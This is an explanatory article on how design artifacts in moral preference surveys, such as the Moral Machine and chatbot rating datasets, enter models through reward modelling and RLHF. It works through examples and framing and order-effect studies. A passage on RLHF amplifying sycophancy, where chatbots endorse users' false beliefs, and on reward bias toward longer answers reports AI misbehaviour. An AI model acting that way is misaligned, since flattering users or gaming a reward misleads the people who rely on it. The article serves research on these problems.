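# How survey design artifacts in large moral preference datasets affect the models trained on them

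## What is a moral preference dataset, and how does a model learn from one?

A moral preference dataset is a large collection of people's answers to moral questions, which researchers use to describe, train or score a decision-making system. The best-known example comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors how self-driving cars should act when an accident is unavoidable. In one of its dilemmas, a car's brakes fail in front of a pedestrian crossing. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die: a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they find preferable, then sees the next dilemma.

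Millions of survey answers now serve as a record of what people think machines ought to do. These answers can also depend on the wording of a question, the order of the options, the cases shown and the mix of people who reply. A model trained on the answers can learn these effects along with people's values.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure what the public expects of self-driving cars in such cases, partly because they reasoned that people will not buy these cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they reject the cars' ethical rules. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers hoped to prompt governments to hold their own consultations, and did not want policymakers to treat the results as the final word on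 what society prefers.

The data come from the site's main mode, called Judge. A session consists of 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other group. The twenty characters include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The user only answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by choosing one outcome. There is no button for "either", "neither" or "undecided", so this is a forced choice.

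The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or large, and high or low social status. Each session has two dilemmas on each of these six, plus one entirely random dilemma. The other three dimensions vary alongside these: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on foot, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

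After the thirteenth dilemma, the site shows users a summary of their choices, which they can share on social networks. The summary names the character they spared most and the one they sacrificed most, and compares the weight they gave each dimension with the average of all earlier users. Anyone who starts a second session has therefore already seen how their first compared with other people's. For this kind of reason, Awad and colleagues also ran a version of their analysis on first complete sessions only.

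### How clicks become numbers

It is hard to infer a user's motives from a single click. A user who spares the passengers in the opening dilemma may care about the boy's age, about the pedestrians breaking the law, or about passengers regardless of who they are. Conjoint analysis separates these possible motives by randomly varying many features of the paired options and estimating how much each feature affects the choice. If young and old characters in a large set of dilemmas are passengers about equally often and face the same mix of traffic signals, then a difference in how often users spare each group comes from age and not from those other features.

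The quantity that comes out is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the average change in the probability of being spared when one feature changes. To compute it, Awad and colleagues split every dilemma into two rows of data, one for each group, and gave a row the value 1 if the user spared that group and 0 otherwise. For age, the calculation is in essence a subtraction, after some reweighting for combinations that the site showed more often than others:

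AMCE of age = (share of young groups spared) − (share of elderly groups spared) = 0.49

The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for elderly ones. Each of these dilemmas set a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survived, so users spared the younger group roughly three times in four. The preference for letting the car stay on course was far weaker, at 0.06, which means users chose that option about 53 times in 100. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

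An AMCE averages over everyone who answered and every combination of the other features, so 0.49 does not describe any particular person. It also does not show whether users would spare a young jaywalker or an elderly pedestrian who has the green light.

Researchers still use the data, in two ways. Some train models on the individual answers. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built a very small neural network, with about 104,000 adjustable parameters. It takes a list of who is in each group, how many of them there are, and which side they are on, and outputs the probability that a person would choose one outcome over the other. It matched 77% of the human choices in dilemmas held out of training. The researchers wanted to look inside the network and find where it had stored preferences such as the one for pregnant women over criminals.

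Others use the human results as a yardstick. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) put up to 10,000 generated dilemmas to each of a range of language models, computed nine AMCEs for each model, and measured how far these lay from the nine human values:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Each m is a model's AMCE on one dimension, and each h is the human AMCE on the same dimension. A shorter distance counts as better alignment, so data that describe the site's visitors become the standard for correct answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) made a similar but looser comparison between the site's pooled answers and two language-model agents, one given extra training toward "rational" preferences and the other toward "moral" ones. These are all research exercises, and none of the models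 controls a car.

### Kidneys, everyday judgments and chatbots

Paired choices also appear in medicine. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm decides who matches with whom. Often several solutions save the same number of patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers to break these ties. The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a policy ought to consider, then built eight fictional patients from the three most popular: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get the one available kidney in each. The study was a proof of concept, and the researchers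 advised against using its results in a real exchange. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), whose interview participants judged three such pairs, describes paired comparison as a popular way to elicit moral preferences for AI.

Datasets of written judgments cover more ordinary situations. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) combined four existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million such judgments. The largest of the four, Social Chemistry, has about 1.5 million entries. The researchers used templates to turn the material into questions and answers, and trained a language model, Delphi, to predict the answers. Delphi outputs that "helping a friend" is good and that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. On examples held back from training, its answers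 matched the human label 92.8% of the time.

Other datasets have since drawn on the Norm Bank. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) took situations from it, generated pictures of them, and collected new human ratings of how acceptable various actions would be in each picture. The resulting dataset, with 21,977 action scenarios, tests the moral judgments of models that process images and text together. In this way, design choices in an early dataset can carry over into a later one whose users never look at the original survey.

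The last kind of data comes from conversations with chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The instructions steered many of the conversations toward the participant's own values or a topic that divides their community. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so the data can be used to study disagreement and to tailor a model to individuals. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data for tailoring, in experiments on personalised fine-tuning (further training of an existing model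 on a narrower set of data).

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) looks similar, but it asked people to rate the harmfulness of prompts that users might send to a chatbot, not of the chatbot's replies. One hundred people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. The researchers favoured borderline prompts, where they expected raters to disagree, and tested how well AI safety models could predict the ratings, including those of particular individuals.

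### From choices to scores

Delphi and the small Moral Machine network learn by predicting the human answer itself. Where people choose between two options, another common approach is to give every option a score and derive the choices from the scores. The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model. It treats each comparison as a contest between two players, a and b, whose strengths are the positive numbers A and B:

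P(a chosen over b) = A / (A + B)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary patients and 100 answers for each pair. Suppose 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Fitting the model gives scores of 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The predicted chance of choosing a over b is then 1.00 / 1.57, or about 0.64. The predictions are 0.71 for a over c and 0.59 for b over c. All three miss the observed shares by about a percentage point, because the model has to fit three shares with only two adjustable scores (the score for a is fixed at 1.00 to set the scale).

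The same researchers obtained scores from the 8,092 comparisons in their real survey, including 1.00 for the young, healthy, light-drinking patient and 0.003 for the elderly, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in remission. Without the scores, a simulated exchange matched about 62% of patients with each profile. With the scores as tie-breakers, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed very little, so this use depended on the ranking of the profiles rather than their exact scores.

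Language-model developers usually write the formula with the logarithms of the strengths. If d is the score of a minus the score of b on this new scale, then

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

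A reward model extends this idea to text that nobody has rated. A table can hold scores for eight patients, but there are too many possible chatbot answers to list, so a neural network reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score. Developers commonly start from an existing language model and add a small layer that produces this number. The training data are pairs of answers in which an annotator, a person recruited to label or rate items, has marked one as better. For each pair, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31; if it trails by one point, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. Slider ratings such as PRISM's can be converted into the same kind of pairs, with an answer rated 80 marked as better than one rated 60, but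 the conversion discards the size of the gap.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model to train a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this last step, the reward model's scores are used in place of the judgment of the people who supplied the preferences.

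When ChatGPT was new, much of the interest in this stage of training was due to RLHF. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component among several, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. It remains the main method for qualities that no program can check, such as moral acceptability. The Bradley-Terry formula is also still used. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used it to fit a reward model to human preference pairs, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) did the same and compared the result with a newer type, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Both projects dealt with preferences among answers in general, not specifically moral questions, but the calculation is the same for any subject.

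### Survey artifacts

Learning from these datasets assumes that each answer reflects the respondent's view. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that RLHF assumes each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling answers from people who disagree recovers the true signal. It uses the term "measurement artifact" for a response that reflects a failure of the measuring process rather than a preference. The slightly broader term "survey artifact" means a systematic pattern in the answers that comes from how the survey was designed or who took it, rather than from the views it was meant to measure.

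Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose people rate chatbot answers on a slider, and their hands are a little unsteady. Some ratings land a few points too high and others a few points too low, and these random errors nearly cancel out in the average of many ratings. Now suppose the slider starts near the top and everyone tends to leave it five points higher than they otherwise would. This error is systematic, so the average is five points too high whether there are a hundred ratings or a million.

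With two-option choices, accidental errors do not fully average out. If 5% of clicks land on the wrong outcome by accident, a true majority of 70% shows up as 68%, however many people answer. Such errors make a preference look weaker than it is, but they cannot reverse it as long as they are rare and equally likely in both directions, whereas a pull toward one particular option can.

The Moral Machine's size protects it only against random error. The standard error of the age effect, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples of this kind, is 0.0008, tiny beside the effect of 0.49. It does not measure any bias that all the samples would share. Awad and colleagues had to assume, for instance, that a user would answer a dilemma the same way wherever it came in the session and whichever outcome appeared on the left. They also switched left and right at random and varied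 the order of the 13 dilemmas, so that a habit of clicking on one side would not systematically favour the young or the old. These precautions do not correct for the missing third option, the scenario generator's choice of which groups to set against each other, or the self-selection of the site's visitors.

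## How does a survey artifact become part of a trained model?

A model trained on survey answers learns to predict what people will click. If the survey's design influenced some of those clicks, the model can predict them well only by reproducing that influence.

### Preference plus design effect

Suppose a survey offers options A and B, and a share p of respondents choose A. The log-odds of A is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when the options are level, positive when A leads and negative when B leads. In the Bradley-Terry model it equals the difference between the two options' scores. A survey artifact splits that difference into two parts:

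log-odds of A = u + d

Here u is the preference, the log-odds that the same people would produce under a neutral design, and d is the shift that the design adds. (Earlier, d stood for the whole score difference.) This split is a simplification, since a design effect can vary between people and between questions.

Say that opinion is evenly divided, so u = 0, and that the page always lists A first, which adds d = 0.4. Then

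P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.599

and 59.9% of respondents choose A, which is 9.9 points too many.

Now train a model on these answers with the same −ln P penalty that reward models use. If the model outputs a probability q for option A, its average penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. A model that outputs 0.5, the true division of opinion, has an average penalty of 0.693. A model that outputs 0.599 has a penalty of 0.674. Training therefore pushes the model away from what people think and toward what they clicked. It ends at log-odds of 0.4, which is u + d, and the answers do not reveal how much of the 0.4 came from each part. People with a real preference of 0.4 and a neutral page would have produced the same data.

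*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's answers but does not reach the model. Its examples include the annotator's identity, lapses in rationality and the day of the week. A survey's layout and wording also fit the definition when the training data record only the options and the choice. The standard theory assumes that the order of the two options makes no difference, so it cannot account for a position effect.

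The same researchers proved that when annotators compare all pairs of options equally often, Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count. Under this voting rule, options are ranked here by their average probability of beating the others. An artifact that helps one option against every rival can therefore change the ranking. Suppose a beats b in 55% of comparisons and c in 60%, while b beats c in 60%. Option a ranks first, with an average win rate of 57.5% compared with 52.5% for b. If a more vivid description then adds 0.4 to the log-odds of b winning each comparison, b beats a 55% of the time and c 69% of the time, which raises its average to 62% and moves it into first place.

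### Why more answers do not help

The standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of answers. With 50 answers in the first example, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points on either side of 59.9%, which includes the true 50%. With ten million answers, the standard error falls below 0.0002 and the margin is about 0.03 points. The estimate is still 9.9 points off, but the true value is now far outside the margin, so the larger survey makes the wrong answer look more certain.

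Differences between respondents may not cancel out the effects of a survey's design, because averaging doesn't remove a shift that pushes many answers the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) analyse this problem for annotators' states, such as strain from reading distressing material for hours. They write the recorded preference as an average over all the states in which people gave their answers. If the shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they behave like extra noise, and more data reduces their influence. If one state is common for a long time and pushes judgments the same way, its influence survives the averaging, even when the annotators work independently. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results. The same reasoning applies to page design, and a fixed layout can produce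 a shared shift more easily than a mood can, because every respondent sees the same page.

A similar objection about RLHF is that inconsistencies in annotators' ratings average out at scale. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistencies are systematic and depend on the conditions of the task, so aggregation may not remove them. They accept that how much this affects finished models is still an open question.

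### What counterbalancing does

Counterbalancing means showing each order, position or wording to equal, randomly chosen shares of respondents. Take a population with a real preference for A of u = 0.8. Under a neutral design, 69.0% would choose A. If every page lists A first and this adds 0.4, the share rises to 76.9%. If instead half the pages list A first and half list B first, the design effect is +0.4 for one half of the respondents and −0.4 for the other:

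(76.9% + 59.9%) / 2 = 68.4%

The error has shrunk from almost eight points to about half a point. The two halves do not cancel exactly because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens toward its ends, so adding 0.4 to the log-odds gains 7.9 points, while subtracting 0.4 loses 9.1. The remaining error is a slight pull toward 50%, which makes the preference look a little weaker than it is.

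A larger design effect pulls the learned log-odds further toward zero. If d were 2 instead of 0.4, the counterbalanced share would be 58.7%, and a model trained on it would learn the right direction of preference, but with log-odds of 0.35 instead of the real 0.8.

If researchers record which order each person saw, they can separate the true preference from the design effect. The log-odds are 1.2 in the half of the data with one order and 0.4 in the half with the other. The true preference is the midpoint, 0.8, and the design effect is half the gap, 0.4. Researchers cannot make this correction if the dataset omits the order.

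A related correction is possible after training. Goel and colleagues found that their small Moral Machine network's predictions depended on which group they entered as the first outcome. They now run each dilemma through the network in both orders and average the two predictions. With u = 0.8 and d = 0.4, this procedure would again give 68.4%. Averaging guarantees that input order doesn't affect the result, but it doesn't remove an artifact that stays with an option wherever the option appears, such as a loaded description.

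### When an artifact looks like a moral weight

A design effect is hardest to notice when it coincides with a morally relevant factor. If the Moral Machine had always drawn the "stay" outcome on the left, and some users tended to click left when unsure, the log-odds of staying in each dilemma would include one term for reluctance to intervene and another for the habit of clicking left. No analysis of the answers could separate the two terms, because they would never vary independently.

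Even a weak habit of choosing the left-hand option would produce the site's entire measured preference for inaction, about 53 choices in 100 (log-odds of 0.12), among people with no view on intervention. An analyst would report a moral preference, and a model trained on the data would give weight to staying on course.

This case is hypothetical, because Awad and colleagues switched the sides at random to prevent it. They also computed every AMCE twice, once from the groups on the left of the screen and once from those on the right. On phones, which show one outcome at a time, they compared the outcome shown by default with the other one. The estimates were very similar and had the same direction, so the position of the pictures does not explain the preference for inaction.

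### From a slight lean to a fixed rule

So far the model has reproduced the artifact at its original size, but the way a system uses the model's output can enlarge it. In the example with u = 0 and d = 0.4, the model gives option A a probability of 59.9%. A system that always takes the more likely option will pick A every time, even though half the population prefers B.

This rule enlarges only some artifacts. If A's real lead is 0.8 and the survey design subtracts 0.4, A is still ahead, so the artifact does not change the decision. The damage occurs on close questions, where a small shift can change which option leads. Moral datasets contain many close questions, partly because researchers deliberately pick contested cases.

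In RLHF the enlargement depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the trained chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(β × reward)

where β measures the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and an artifact in the preference data has given one of them 0.4 more reward. At β = 1 the chatbot gives that answer 59.9% of the time, at β = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and at β = 10 the figure is 98%. The researchers find a similar pattern for best-of-N selection, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If half of all answers have a favoured feature and the rewards are otherwise equal, the best of four will have it about 94% of the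 time.

They study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They show that optimisation can strengthen this tendency but does not create it, so it must come from the reward and, when the reward is learned from human comparisons, from the feedback. The shift is small when the starting model almost never or almost always produces the behaviour, since there is then little to reweight. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried.

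*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF also greatly amplifies a slight skew toward longer answers in the preference data. The reward model may exaggerate a pattern before any chatbot trains on its scores. To look for this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly a feature of an answer correlates with human preferences and with the reward model's preferences. If the second correlation is much stronger, the model may have turned a subtle artifact of its training data into a strong preference. Agreement and length are properties of the answers, not of a survey page, so this evidence concerns only amplification. Tracing the whole path from survey design to trained model requires experiments that vary the collection method and then train models on the resulting data.

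### A vote among 1.3 million models

The first published use of the Moral Machine data was a complete system for turning respondents' clicks into decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) observed that even ethicists do not agree on principles that a programmer could write down. It proposed learning a model of each person's preferences and letting the models vote. The proof of concept had four steps, and a survey artifact would pass through each of them differently.

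The first step is data collection. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the site, about 14 each. Any effect of the survey's design enters the data at this step, as part of the visitors' answers.

In the second step, they fitted a separate model to each visitor. The model describes an outcome with 23 numbers: a count for each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each visitor has a weight for each number, and the weighted sum is the outcome's utility. The chance that the visitor chooses outcome x over outcome z is

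P(x chosen over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is now the visitor's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula has no constant term, and the 23 numbers include neither the side of the screen nor whether the car swerves. A habit of clicking left therefore has no place of its own in the model, and neither does a sincere reluctance to swerve. Because the site randomised both, they mostly add noise to a visitor's weights.

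An artifact that is tied to a character type directly changes the weight the model learns for that character. The site's drawings may be an example. If many people mistake an elderly man for a younger one, the weight for elderly men moves toward the weight for men in general. Visitors could click a button for a written description of the dilemma, and Awad and colleagues found larger effects among those who did. They took this as a sign that the main results may understate people's preferences, since some characters are hard to recognise from the drawings. However, visitors who ask for a description may also differ from the rest in other ways.

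The third step averages the weights of all the visitors into a single list, because a car could not consult 1.3 million models in a split second. Averaging divides the typical size of independent personal errors by the square root of 1,303,778, or about 1,100, while a shift that everyone shares comes through at full size. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that visitors may be poorly informed or hasty, and expected that "much of this noise cancels out" in the last two steps. That is reasonable only for the personal errors. (Whether each visitor should count equally is a separate question, about who answered.)

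In the fourth step, the system computes the average utility of each option in a dilemma and chooses the highest. The researchers proved that, given the averaged model, this option would win or tie for first under a wide class of voting rules, including plurality and Borda count, so the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Because the system always chooses the option with the highest average utility, an artifact in the averaged weights either leaves a decision unchanged or reverses it.

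The study's best-known result, an accuracy of 98.2%, is how often the averaged model chose the same option as a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 two-option test dilemmas. With ten options, the figure was 95.1%. The averaged model and the simulated vote both come from models fitted to the same answers, so the test measures how much the averaging step loses. An artifact shared by all the models would not lower the score. The researchers said they could not run the corresponding test of the second step because nobody knows what all 1.3 million people would choose in a given dilemma.

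They also doubted that 14 answers per person were enough. In a simulation with ten features and artificial voters, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right decision 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. Later projects addressed this weakness. Kim and colleagues assumed that individual weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model could draw on everyone's answers, and they predicted choices more accurately. Lee and colleagues applied the approach to food donations in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen stakeholders, such as volunteers and recipient organisations, helped decide which groups should receive food. Many of them answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. Neither pooling answers across people nor collecting more from each person removes, by itself, a shift caused by the questions.

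### Neural networks and held-out accuracy

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) replaced the simple weighted sum with a neural network that learned the pattern from the data. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. The network has 42 inputs: the 20 character counts for each side, the side the car is heading for, and the crossing signal. They trained it with the same kind of penalty as above and compared it with simpler models built from psychological theory. The best of their starting models gave each character a fixed value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally.

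The simple model had to give a girl on the left the same value as a girl on the right. The network did not have this restriction, which helps if the restriction is wrong but also means the network could learn a bias toward one side that the simple model could not represent. With little data the network did worse than the simple models, but with enough data it overtook them, reaching 76.8% accuracy against their 75.6%.

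The network also recovered part of the survey's structure. The site does not show users which of its six character contrasts, such as old against young, a dilemma is built around. When the researchers gave the network these contrasts as extra inputs, it did better on small datasets but about the same on large ones. They concluded that, with enough data, the original network could construct the contrasts from the character counts alone. They think this reflects how people respond to the dilemmas. It also means that a model of the answers can come to depend on the contrasts the survey's designers chose.

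A large dataset protects a network from some errors. In one dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 people who saw it chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so. The network predicted 16.8% for the first dilemma, and Agrawal and colleagues trusted the prediction over the data. They treat each observation as a true value plus random noise that averages zero. An error confined to one dilemma is close enough to such noise for the network to smooth it out. If the survey format shifted responses to all 45 dilemmas in the same direction, the others would share the error, so comparing them would not reveal it.

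Held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data kept back from training, also fails to reveal the artifact when the test data come from the same survey. Agrawal and colleagues split their data by dilemma, so the network was never tested on a dilemma it had trained on. But the test dilemmas came from the same site, with the same drawings, question and two options. In the example with u = 0 and d = 0.4, a model that always predicts A scores 59.9% on new answers from the same survey, while a model that favors neither option scores 50%, so learning the artifact raises the score. On a survey that lists B first, the always-A model would score 40.1%, and the problem would be obvious.

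To estimate the best possible accuracy, the researchers predicted the majority answer to each dilemma in the data, which was correct 80.4% of the time. The remaining answers came from people who disagreed with the majority on the same dilemma. A model that reached this ceiling would have to give the same majority answers, so it would reproduce every effect the survey's design had on them.

Correcting for a suspected artifact can make a model look worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues on two ways of weakening the link between answer length and reward, one of which balances the lengths in the training data. Both made the model less accurate overall at predicting human preferences. They also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer, so they may have removed some real preference. Researchers cannot tell from the accuracy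 score alone whether a model has lost an artifact or a value.

Repeating a study with new people only partly helps to rule out survey artifacts. Agrawal and colleagues tested three patterns from their models in preregistered experiments with 2,086 participants recruited online. One was that people protect criminals less than other humans when the alternative is a dog. This pattern replicated, with participants saving criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than other human characters. The result is good evidence that the pattern was not an accident of one dataset. But the researchers drew the new dilemmas with the Moral Machine's own design tool, so an effect of the pictures or the two-option format would also have replicated. Goel and colleagues, whose network reached a similar accuracy in 2026, also tested it on unseen dilemmas from the same site. To find out whether either network has learned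 an artifact, researchers would need answers to the same dilemmas in a different format.

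## How much do wording and order change moral answers?

A design effect of 0.4 in log-odds, the size in the examples above, turns an even split into roughly 60 to 40. Psychologists have measured effects of this kind by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same moral question. The results range from no detectable change to a reversal of the majority view, and they depend heavily on the dilemma.

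### "Kill" and "save"

Many of these experiments use trolley cases. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept diverting the trolley, but most reject pushing the person.

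Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants dilemmas with a "kill" wording and the other half the same dilemmas with a "save" wording. The wording strongly influenced the answers, even though the outcomes were identical. In the Switch case, people agreed more readily to divert the trolley when the question described this as saving the five rather than killing the one. Petrinovich and O'Neill also tested the order of dilemmas, and cautioned that framing effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

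Some of the largest effects come from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in 1981. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, put a version of it to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. An unusual disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same numbers as deaths: 600 people will die under Program A, and so on. (Some read about a nuclear accident instead, with similar results.)

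Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky program when the options described deaths, and 32% when they described people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap is about 2.1 in log-odds for the philosophers and 1.9 for the others. In both groups the wording changed which program most people chose, so models trained on different versions would learn opposite majorities.

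The disease problem is an extreme case. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of equivalent outcomes. Most of the results came from the disease problem or variations on it. The paper measured each effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. (This d is unrelated to the design effect d above.) Where each participant saw only one wording, the average d was 0.50, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

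That average is probably too high. Few small experiments with weak effects had been published, and many results clustered at the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that journals or researchers had filtered out less impressive results. McDonald and colleagues used a standard procedure that estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in. Adding 93 hypothetical results lowered the average to 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

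To compare these numbers with the earlier examples, one can multiply Cohen's d by π/√3, or about 1.81, which gives an approximate gap in log-odds:

0.50 × 1.81 ≈ 0.91 and 0.22 × 1.81 ≈ 0.40

Suppose a neutral wording would split people evenly and the two wordings shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. A gap of 0.91 then gives 61% support under one wording and 39% under the other, while a gap of 0.40 gives 55% and 45%. Using only one wording creates a design effect of half the gap. On the corrected estimate, that effect is about 0.2, which is half the size used in the examples.

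The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so neither average reliably predicts the effect in a particular survey. The original disease problem produced somewhat larger effects than the other scenarios (0.55 versus 0.46). The size of the effect did not differ statistically significantly by whether lives were at stake, whether participants were students, or whether they answered online or in a laboratory. Survey designers therefore can't count on avoiding these effects by running a survey online or leaving out life-and-death cases.

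Answers can also depend on which word the question uses for the judgment. O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, described 15 situations to people online and asked whether the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. Part of this difference reflects what the words mean, since someone can sensibly think an act is wrong but not forbidden. The difference becomes an artifact when a dataset pools answers to differently worded questions under one label, such as "unacceptable". According to *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, which tested seven such terms with 660 people, earlier evidence on whether researchers can treat them as synonyms is mixed.

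### What came before

Order effects can be as large as wording effects, but they are more selective. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) asked 50 people at the University of Göttingen about a runaway train heading for three railway workers. An employee can save the workers, but only by causing the death of one stranger. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether he should do so in five versions of the story, each with a different method. Half began with Push, in which he pushes the stranger, and ended with the standard case, in which he redirects the train by pressing a switch. The other half saw the cases in reverse order.

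The standard case received an average rating of 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. The share of participants who disagreed with the action rose from 32% to 68%. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. In a separate group of 100 students who each judged only one case, the standard case averaged 4.45 and Push 1.95, so the standard case was rated unusually low when it came last.

This happened because participants kept an initial "no" more often than an initial "yes". Of the 20 who began by rejecting Push, only three switched to agreement at any point in the sequence. Of the 17 who began by accepting the standard case, 11 had switched to disagreement by the time they reached Push.

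The experiment was small, and the researchers arranged the cases to make the effect as strong as possible. Each case differed only slightly from the one before, so participants had no obvious place to change their minds. The shift is smaller with two cases. Wiegmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues in which 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they saw Switch first and 78% when they saw Push first, while acceptance of Push hardly changed. They also reanalysed data from Petrinovich and O'Neill, who had found that order mattered in one series of dilemmas but had no major effect in two others. When Wiegmann and colleagues compared individual dilemmas, they found at least one in each series whose ratings changed with order. For example, on a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that dilemma came first and 1.5 when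 it followed two about killing a healthy person to save five patients.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested order on a much larger sample. Their participants rated actions from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). Diverting the trolley (Switch) averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a Cohen's d of 0.62. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, so order can probably shift judgments of such cases too, but much less easily. Participants were also more likely to give both cases the same rating when Push came first (45%) than when Switch did (24%).

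### Experts and careful readers

Philosophers have argued that findings about laypeople may not carry over to people trained to think about moral cases, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense. For similar reasons, an AI developer who suspects that untrained or hasty respondents cause wording and order effects might pay for expert annotators.

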